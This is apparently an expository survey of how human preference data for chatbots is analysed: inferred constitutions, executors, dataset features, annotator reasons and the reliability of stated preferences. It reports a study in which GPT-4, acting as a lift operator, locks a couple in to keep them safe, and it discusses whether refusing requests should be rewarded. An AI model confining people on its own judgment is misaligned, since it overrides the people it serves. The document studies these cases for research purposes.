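
| Choose the answer that… | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| gives the essentials correctly and completely, unless too much detail gets in the way | 68% | Short reply |
| gives concrete specifics, unless the user asked for brevity | 64% | Long reply |
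| uses bullet points and numbered steps | 61% | Long reply |
| gives steps to follow, unless the user wants a product recommendation | 60% | Not applicable |

The long reply wins a majority vote by two to one, but the short reply wins a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies.

Which verdict is better supported depends on whether the principles' errors are independent. If they are, we can add up the evidence as log-odds. The short reply has ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 in its favour and the long one has ln(0.64/0.36) + ln(0.61/0.39) = 1.02, so the majority vote is right. But if answers with numbered lists nearly always contain more specifics too, the two votes for the long reply are one piece of evidence, with log-odds of about 0.58, and the short reply should win. The constitution includes neither the accuracies nor the overlap between principles.

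Human annotators face the same choice about how to combine principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An annotator might want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing alarm. Annotators who accept all these aims but rank them differently will choose different answers, so two people with the same constitution can disagree without either being careless. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude in applying principles "alignment discretion".

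### Comparing executors

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters across 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models. They also tested a refined discovery step called ICAI+, which tries each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. In most runs, it drops principles that rarely apply or are right less than 55% of the time. If a principle is right between 55% and 65% of the time, a language model rewrites it using some pairs on which the principle succeeded and some on which it failed. The rewritten principles often contain an exception, like the first two in the necklace table.

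For both methods, they then built a constitution of up to 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. On Chatbot Arena, larger constitutions did worse because weak principles began to outvote better ones.

| Executor | Reconstruction accuracy, ICAI | Reconstruction accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with the language model, ICAI | Agreement with the language model, ICAI+ |
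|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Sum of many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The accuracies are averages with margins of about two or three percentage points, and the margins for agreement are about four to six.

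With the unrefined principles, the language model and the majority vote gave different verdicts on 26.6% of pairs. Only two verdicts are possible, so exactly one was right each time they differed. Their overall accuracies imply that the language model was right in about 57% of these cases. With the refined principles, they differed on 21.6% of pairs, and the language model was right in about 52%. Being able to weigh the principles in context therefore added almost nothing to the language model's accuracy once the principles were better. A developer who wants to see how each verdict was reached can count votes instead and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

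Some of the original gap came from overfitting. Clifford and colleagues chose the principles for their success in majority votes on the training pairs. Majority voting reached 69.5% on those pairs but fell to 60.7% on new ones. The language model's verdicts depended less on which principles were on the list, and it fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%.

That stability suggests that the language model relied partly on its own standard for a good answer. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle covered 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520, and the median accuracy was 100%. These principles in effect encoded single choices. On the test pairs, the median coverage was zero. The majority vote was right on 61.7% of the test pairs, but the language model reached 68.0% with the same constitution. Neither coverage nor accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a constitution will do.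 Refining the principles improved both, but raised the language model's reconstruction accuracy by only one point on average.

### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

The single decision tree did worst, although in theory a tree can represent any way of combining votes. A decision tree checks one principle's vote, branches according to the result, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which contains the verdict. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs an enormous number of leaves to reproduce a majority vote exactly.

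Suppose there are 29 principles and each votes for answer A or answer B. A leaf with the verdict A can only be correct if the path to it has already found 15 votes for A. If it has found 14 or fewer, all the remaining principles might vote for B and change the result. So at most 14 votes are still unknown at such a leaf, and it covers at most 2¹⁴ of the possible voting patterns. A wins in half of all patterns, or 2²⁸. The tree therefore needs at least

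2²⁸ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁴ = 16,384

leaves for A alone. In general, d principles require at least 2^((d − 1)/2) leaves, where d is odd.

A decision tree can represent a priority vote far more easily. The tree tests the most accurate principle first, stops if that principle favours either answer, and moves on to the next if it doesn't apply. With 29 principles, the tree has 59 leaves, two for each principle and one for the case where none applies.

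The training sets had at most 800 pairs, so most of the 16,384 leaves would contain no data. Developers also limit the size of a tree to keep it readable. Small trees resemble priority votes, and with the refined principles, the learned trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. The proof concerns an exact match over every possible pattern of votes. A smaller tree can come fairly close when the principles overlap, and the same learned trees agreed with the majority vote on 83.7% of pairs.

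Adding up many small trees avoids the problem because each tree can contribute a little to the total, much as each principle contributes one vote. With the refined principles, this executor matched the majority vote but didn't beat it. If annotators combined these principles in some subtler way, a few hundred choices were too few to reveal it.

### One principle, several readings

The last step, counting votes, is visible, but a language model still decides each vote. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time for unrefined principles and 73.0% for refined ones. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for unrefined principles, but its full results show that this is the refined figure.) When the same model applied the same principles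 again, it agreed with its earlier votes 80.5% of the time.

Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency. If each model's vote flips at random about 11% of the time, a model will repeat its own vote 80.5% of the time, and two models that interpret every principle identically will agree with each other equally often. For agreement to fall to 72.2%, the models must also interpret the principles in opposite ways in about 14% of cases.

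Agreement also varied widely between models. The smallest, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others only 66% of the time. Without it, the average for unrefined principles rises to 75%. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agrees with itself. Clifford and colleagues conclude that constitutions don't transfer reliably between language models, though their figures suggest that this may be less of a problem among more capable ones.

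Findeis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they transferred a whole constitution between models. GPT-4o had produced the constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval choices and reached 70.0% with it. Claude 3 Opus reached 58.9% with the same constitution and Claude 3 Haiku reached 59.7%, both well above their results without a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with GPT-4o's constitutions for the same task, so it largely failed to follow principles that conflicted with its usual preferences.

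An example from He and colleagues shows how a model's reading of a rule can change even within one conversation. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown against a deadly virus asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

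Courts reduce this kind of variation by clarifying the law and by following accepted methods of interpretation. He et al. tested similar approaches with language models, using 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations with chatbots. They rewrote rules on which a panel of models disagreed, and in a separate test they told the models how to interpret the rules. Both changes made the models' judgements significantly more consistent. But consistency isn't enough for inferring values, because the models could all interpret a rule in a way that the annotators would reject.

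### What the text contributes

One way to measure how much a constitution contributes is to replace it with an irrelevant one. Henneking and Beger did this using principles about matters such as preferring cats to dogs. On pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset in which one answer was rated clearly higher, a language model reproduced 47.0% of the choices with the irrelevant constitution and 71.2% with an inferred one, so the content of the principles evidently mattered. On 500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the figures were 56.6% and 60.7%, so well over half of the improvement on chance didn't depend on what the principles were about. Discussing a similar dataset, Henneking and Beger suggest that the model had difficulty choosing a harmful answer even when told to consider only the rules.

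This control may still overstate how much the text explains. A principle such as "provides a clear and accurate explanation" is relevant to most pairs, but it leaves the model to decide what counts as clear. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did better when asked to rank the answers as people would than when given five inferred principles. An instruction to choose the answer people would prefer can therefore reproduce most of the choices without explaining any of them. Clifford and colleagues compared executors but didn't include a language model without a constitution, so we can't tell how much of the 65.5% came from the principles.

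Principles also differ in how much of the explanation for an annotator's choice is in their text and how much is in the model that applies them. A short program could check which answer contains a numbered list, and its votes would nearly match GPT-4o-mini's, so almost all of the explanation is in that principle's text. No short program could decide which answer gives "the most correct and complete essential information", and two capable language models may disagree about it. When a principle like that predicts an annotator's choice, most of the explanation is in the model that applied it.

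## What seven preference datasets can and do show

A rule inferred from choices can only include attributes that differed between the paired answers. If every answer in a dataset is long, the choices can't reveal a preference for short ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore examine the answers before the choices. They use "measurable preferences" for the attributes that differ between a dataset's paired answers, and "expressed preferences" for the attributes that predict which answer people chose.

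For a prompt p, answers A and B and a choice y, they write the probability of one record as

P(p) · P(A, B | p) · P(y | A, B, p)

The first two terms determine what the judgements can measure, even before anyone makes them. If the options never differ in an attribute, the judgements give no evidence about how people value it, as with the lava missing from Alice's training map. If two attributes do differ but always favour the same answer, as length and accuracy did in our earlier example, the judgements can't separate their effects.

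### From pairs of answers to named features

An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting B's numbers from A's gives a representation of how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret it. Movva and colleagues make it readable with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, sets most of them to zero and is trained to rebuild the original difference from the rest. On average, four features are nonzero per pair. With so few, the network rebuilds the differences most accurately if each feature represents one that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using a list and the other prose. A feature for lists is positive if A has the list, negative if B has it and zero if the answers don't differ in this way.

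The network is not given the choices, so a developer could run this step before paying any annotators. The analyst sets the number of features. With 128 features instead of 32, the features predicted choices no better on average and overlapped more, but on one dataset the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72.

Next, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description that best matches the feature's values if the correlation is statistically significant. Between 16 and 31 features per dataset passed this test.

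The names are only approximate, since the average correlation was 0.33. In the Reddit data, for example, the feature called "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises an answer's chance of winning, but the one called "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it.

The last step relates each feature z to the choices, with ℓ as the difference in word count:

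P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Movva and colleagues report the effect as a change in win rate. This is answer A's predicted chance of beating answer B when A has more of the attribute, minus its chance when B has more, with the difference in length held constant. A change of −31 percentage points means the answer with more of the attribute wins about 34.5% of the time, because 34.5 − 65.5 = −31. Like the principles in an inferred constitution, the attributes may predict choices without causing them.

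### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and then tested how well all the features together predict choices. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same choices and a simpler model on the full embeddings.

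| Dataset | 32 features | Embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

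The features retain 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing, so making them readable loses fairly little of that gain. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the full embeddings already fall far short of the reward model, which accounts for most of the loss. The embeddings cover only the answers, and whether an answer is harmful often depends on the prompt. Adding information about how prompt and answer interact raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only part of the gap to the reward model.

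Community Alignment also contains annotators' written explanations, which the method never uses. In a sample of 5,000 choices, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, as judged by a language model, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The features therefore pick out many of the things annotators talk about. But the test ignored direction, so praising an answer for discussing AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". The result therefore doesn't confirm that the method correctly infers what people like.

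Movva and colleagues also compared their ten strongest features per dataset with ten principles from inverse constitutional AI. Across five datasets, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices after controlling for the others, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general, and on Chatbot Arena they included neither the preference for formatted text nor the votes against refusals. But when one regression included all the predictors for a dataset, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found predictors the other had missed.

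### How the choice of answers limits what can be learned

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment had a single model write several answers together, with instructions to represent diverse values. In PRISM, the features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they concern content, such as luxury or budget travel, tradition, and social justice. PRISM can therefore show whether people want a chatbot to discuss religion, but it shows much less about whether they want religious advice.

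Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who created Community Alignment, tested the effect of sampling directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They had GPT-4o choose between answers to PRISM's prompts according to one fixed value at a time, such as respect for tradition, and then trained language models on the choices. When the answers were sampled independently, whether from one model or 21, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more than the original model did only about half the time. When one model had written diverse answers together, the figure was around 70% to 90%. GPT-4o applied the same values in each case, so the difference came from the answers.

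This is because models resemble one another. On a set of everyday prompts, four independent answers from a model included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%.

Asking a model for diverse answers can also produce irrelevant ones. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, but most of them appear in conversations where nobody had asked about it. For example, someone asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and one answer begins by saying that sustainability should come first. Since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, general opposition to sustainability seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice, and warn that a reward model could learn to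 penalise sustainability even where it matters.

### Preferences that conflict

The seven datasets also include PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and the training data for the language model Tulu 3. Some of the largest or most interesting effects are:

| Dataset | Answers that… | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuse the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | use headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
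| HH-RLHF | engage with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | express uncertainty or deflect the question | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfil a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | decline to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | assert definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | use prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Reddit | use informal language or slang | +7 |

These features come from a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, the Arena feature covers refusals in general, while the HH-RLHF one covers only violent or illegal requests. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues chose twelve attributes and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Direct, specific answers did well across the datasets, but other effects changed sign from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes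 helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was popular on Arena but had the largest negative effect of all the attributes in PRISM.

Developers often train on several such datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

### Different values or different tasks

It's tempting to conclude that Arena users value freedom and HH-RLHF annotators value safety. But the two groups were doing different things.

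*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. In one part, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and were told to pick the more harmful answer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that a model trained on choices from the second part gives the more harmful answer the lower score. Much of the apparent preference for refusing violent requests may therefore come from people who picked the violent answer as instructed. Their choices show that they could recognise harm, but not whether they wanted a chatbot to refuse requests.

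The two instructions also produce conflicts within the dataset, because a refusal can lose in the first part and win in the second. This may explain some of the errors reported in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), where a language model compared HH-RLHF choices with similar ones that seemed to contradict them. The model flagged about 15% of a random sample as wrong.

On Chatbot Arena, visitors judge answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks for an erotic story and gets one story and one refusal will probably vote for the story. People who think a chatbot should refuse such requests seldom make them, so they rarely get to vote on the refusals. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes generally agreed well with those of expert raters, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the votes.

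The other datasets differ in similar ways:

| Dataset | Who judged | What they compared | What counts as a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data | Answers from Anthropic's models | The more helpful answer, or the one not picked as more harmful |
| Chatbot Arena | Anyone who visited the site | Answers from two anonymous models | The better answer to one's own prompt |
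| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Answers from 21 models | The highest-ranked answer over the lowest-ranked |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Mostly answers written to be diverse | The best of four |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Comments written by other people | At least ten upvotes, and at least twice as many as the other comment |

Datasets can conflict even when the people judging share the same values. Suppose everyone likes jokes in casual conversation and dislikes them in serious conversation, so that an answer with a joke wins 70% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. If 80% of a dataset's conversations are casual, jokes win 62% of the time overall, a change in win rate of +24 points. If only 20% are casual, they win 38% of the time, a change of −24 points. Real datasets may differ in a similar way. PRISM's organisers encouraged people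 to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, while a Reddit reader scrolling past a stranger's question may upvote a comment just because it's funny.

The date of a judgement can matter too. In 2023 and 2024, Arena visitors could also vote that both answers were bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models that never changed, and found that for the same two models the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in visitors can't fully explain the rise. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often as before. Comparing choices between answers from different years is therefore probably safer than comparing verdicts on whether an answer was good enough.

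To separate values from tasks and populations, researchers would have to give the same pairs to different groups and vary the instructions. Zhang and colleagues did part of this in a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from the same set of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite answer to each. The answers were the same in every country, apart from translation. People within each country differed widely in whether they favoured traditional or secular answers, but the five countries had similar distributions. The survey's two dimensions of values came from research that did find differences between countries on them, using questions about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts don't bring out those differences. So the values people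 express can depend on what they ask a chatbot about, even when the population and the answers are held fixed.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues regard many of the Arena votes against refusals as unsafe, and tested the effect of reversing them. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on the other questions didn't change significantly.

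The test is good evidence that these pairs had been teaching the reward model to penalise refusals. A developer can also use the feature to find the pairs without reading the whole dataset. But the new labels express the researchers' values and contradict the voters'. In one of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a user asked for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other declined. Reasonable people could prefer the interview, but reversing the vote trains the reward model to prefer the refusal.

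The same change affects public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's scores with 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Differences between annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so it can show whether people doing the same task want different things. Movva and colleagues let each annotator a have her own weight on feature j, drawn from a bell curve:

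β_{j,a} ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

Here β_j is the average weight and τ_j measures how much people differ. For prose instead of lists, the average is −0.37 and τ is 0.42, by far the largest spread of any feature. Most annotators prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer prose. For sustainability, the average is −0.28 and τ is 0.22, which implies that about 10% favour answers that mention it.

The weight on sustainability also varies with annotators' politics and country. Politics shouldn't matter if people rejected those answers only because they were irrelevant, so some of the effect may reflect values. But annotators wrote many of the prompts, and people with different politics may have asked about different things. An analysis would be more convincing if it used only the 2,500-plus prompts in the dataset for which at least ten people judged the same answers.

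Even then, annotators may differ for reasons other than their values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will judge consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the misunderstanding. A clearer instruction might remove their disagreement, but it wouldn't remove a real difference in values.

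Some judgements may not express a preference at all. The same paper examined 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper classifies 25 of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as cases where the person had no real preference, mostly because there was so little to judge. Another participant rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. She may have seen it first as balanced and later as evasive, in which case both scores reflect something she cares about.

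A preference that predicts someone's later choices is less likely to be a passing one. Movva and colleagues tested whether a person's preference between prose and lists does this. They fitted a general model to the less active annotators, then adjusted only the weight on the prose-or-lists feature for each more active annotator, using between one and 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's remaining choices rose by up to 1.1 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain from adjusting a single weight. With only a few conversations, choosing those in which the feature was strongest worked better than choosing at random.

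Barreto and colleagues' method also learns weights for each person, but its features are unnamed. With named features, a developer can adapt a chatbot to someone's taste in formatting without adapting it to her politics. Movva and colleagues could test this only on Community Alignment, and even there they couldn't estimate many personal weights at once for most annotators, who had made too few choices.

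## Asking annotators for their reasons

An annotator can also tell the developer why she chose an answer. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. A user typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other offered to help, picked out the two words that made no sense and asked for more context. The annotator preferred the second reply, writing that the first was "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. An analyst who saw only her choice might have inferred that she values detail, because the second reply is longer and more detailed.

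How much a reason adds depends on how often people report their reasons correctly. Suppose the annotator who chose the short necklace reply adds that she wanted a quick answer. Based on her choice alone, the probability that brevity was her reason was 30%. If annotators name their true reason 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random, her comment raises this to 84%. If they are right only 40% of the time, it rises to 46%, the same as after the second comparison. If they are right 25% of the time, it stays at 30%, because her comment adds no information.

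### A constitution built from reasons

*Beyond Preferences* proposes Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which derives principles from what people write, whereas inverse constitutional AI uses a language model to infer the reasons behind people's choices. GCAI uses the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for particular choices and a survey in which PRISM participants described how an AI should behave in general. The survey matters because choices between two polite, harmless answers give no evidence about how much people mind rudeness or harm.

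A language model first rewrites each comment as one or more general principles. The method then groups similar principles and has a language model summarise the five most central ones in each group. A principle based on annotators' reasons gets the score

correct predictions / (pairs to which it is relevant + 9)

The 9 in the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all 10 of its relevant pairs scores 0.53, while one that is right on 140 of 200 scores 0.67. The PRISM statements don't refer to any pair of answers, so GCAI ranks the groups of principles drawn from them by how close together the principles in each group are. This rewards similar wording, so three people who used nearly the same words could outrank thirty who expressed a shared concern in different ways. The final constitution takes the top five principles from each source.

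Fifty-one people compared this constitution with one that inverse constitutional AI had produced from the HelpSteer2 choices alone:

| Question | Preferred the grounded constitution | Preferred the one from choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
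| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Another 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each constitution, and the difference almost disappeared. On a five-point scale, average personal agreement was 4.44 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for those from choices alone. The principles from choices alone also scored higher for fairness, at 4.33 against 4.08. *Beyond Preferences* concludes that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that the constitution from choices alone covers less. One of its principles favours "a detailed, well-explained answer" and another, a few lines later, favours detailed information about the topic. Few people would object to either, but its ten principles leave out honesty and harm altogether.

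The survey doesn't show that asking for reasons made the difference, because half of the grounded constitution came from a different source, the PRISM statements. All 70 of the participants' explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Words related to safety appear in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 10.7% of the PRISM statements, and words related to fairness appear in 0.7% and 11.5%. The principles that participants preferred therefore probably came mostly from the PRISM statements. A fairer test would compare principles derived from reasons with principles derived from choices, using the same pairs for both. It would also measure how well each set predicts new choices, since people can approve of a constitution that describes the original annotators badly.

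### What people leave unsaid

We can also learn from the attributes that an annotator's reasons leave out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, give the example of a forager who prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape. They infer that weight didn't matter to her and that she would make the same choice if the two weights were swapped, so they add that comparison to the data. When she leaves out several attributes, every combination of swaps gives another comparison. If she mentions only one of six attributes, a single choice yields up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons.

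This would resolve the earlier example in which the longer answer was always the more accurate one. There the choices determined only the sum of the two weights, w_L + w_A = 2.2. Suppose the annotators mention accuracy and never length. Swapping the lengths creates pairs in which the shorter answer is the more accurate one, and it wins 90% of them. The model must now also satisfy

σ(w_A − w_L) = 0.9, so w_A − w_L = 2.2

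which gives accuracy a weight of 2.2 and length a weight of 0. But nobody judged the new pairs. The developer has replaced the comparisons she should have collected with the annotators' word about what they would have chosen.

Annotators may also leave out a feature they care about because it is the same in both options. If both mushrooms smell pleasant, the forager has no reason to mention smell, even if she would never eat a stinky one. Peng and colleagues allow for this by swapping only the values that the two mushrooms have. Swapping two identical smells changes nothing, so that pair provides no evidence about whether smell matters to her.

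They also ask which mushroom is better on each attribute separately. The reward is a sum of one term per attribute, so the Bradley-Terry loss can apply to a single attribute as well as to a whole mushroom:

loss = ½ × (loss on whole mushrooms) + ½ × (loss on single attributes)

In simulations, the full method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than learning from choices alone. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six attributes mattered, as expected, since swapping produces the most extra data in that case.

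Thirty-six people then answered 30 questions each. Twelve only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared them attribute by attribute, and twelve did both and described in words what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, again especially when few attributes mattered. That group didn't take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than the group that only chose, but twelve people per group is too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

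However, Peng and colleagues had given every participant the reward function, which listed how many points each attribute was worth, so the participants knew their reasons before they chose. The study shows that people can put a known reason into words that a learning method can use, but an annotator comparing two chatbot answers has no such list and has to work out her reason herself.

### Do people know why they chose?

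In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know the reasons for their judgements, because they have little access to the processes behind them. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

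*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this conclusion confuses the decision process with its causes. A shopper may be right that she chose a pair because it seemed the best made, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Similarly, an annotator who writes that a reply sounded friendlier may be describing her decision accurately. Her reason would then be good evidence that she values friendliness, even if the order of the replies affected how friendly each one sounded.

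Later experiments test whether people notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed that no experimental programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article, apart from one they had started themselves. In their experiment published in 2005, people picked one of two faces and then explained their choice, sometimes after the researchers had secretly swapped the faces. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

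*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to chatbot answers. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. Four times per person, the page that asked for a reason showed the rejected answer and described it as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 cases, the person didn't object. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

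Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence didn't always mean that someone had missed it. Some of the written reasons also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the page. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other. Still, if people can write a convincing reason for an answer they rejected, a developer can't tell whether a reason is true from how convincing it is.

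Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with each option described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision researchers had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

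Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their weights by watching their own choices, as an outsider would. They showed other people the same choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers averaged 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the choosers seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal.

The two sets of results are compatible. Nobody would think of being on the far right as a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, whereas Morris and colleagues put every relevant attribute on the screen and told participants in advance to notice how they were choosing. About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Chatbot annotators face a harder task, because nobody has divided the answers into attributes for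 them. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted whose reports were reliable.

### Is there a preference to explain?

Even a perceptive annotator can't give the reason for a preference she doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations express no preference, or one that the annotator put together on the spot. They draw on decades of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Other researchers found that people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately.

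Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' own evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were on a 100-point scale. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for wording. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One pair was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated the first request at 100 and the second at 0.

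A single researcher judged whether the requests in each pair were equivalent. In another pair, one request asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other omits that phrase and asks for detailed steps. Some annotators may have been responding to this difference. On the third pair, which asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart.

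Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a response reflects a stable preference:

| Test | What the annotator judges | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item on different occasions | She has no real preference |
| Framing | The same question in different words | She is constructing a preference from the wording |
| Order | The same two answers in the opposite order | She is answering carelessly |
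| Related items | Different items that involve the same value | She has no settled view on it |

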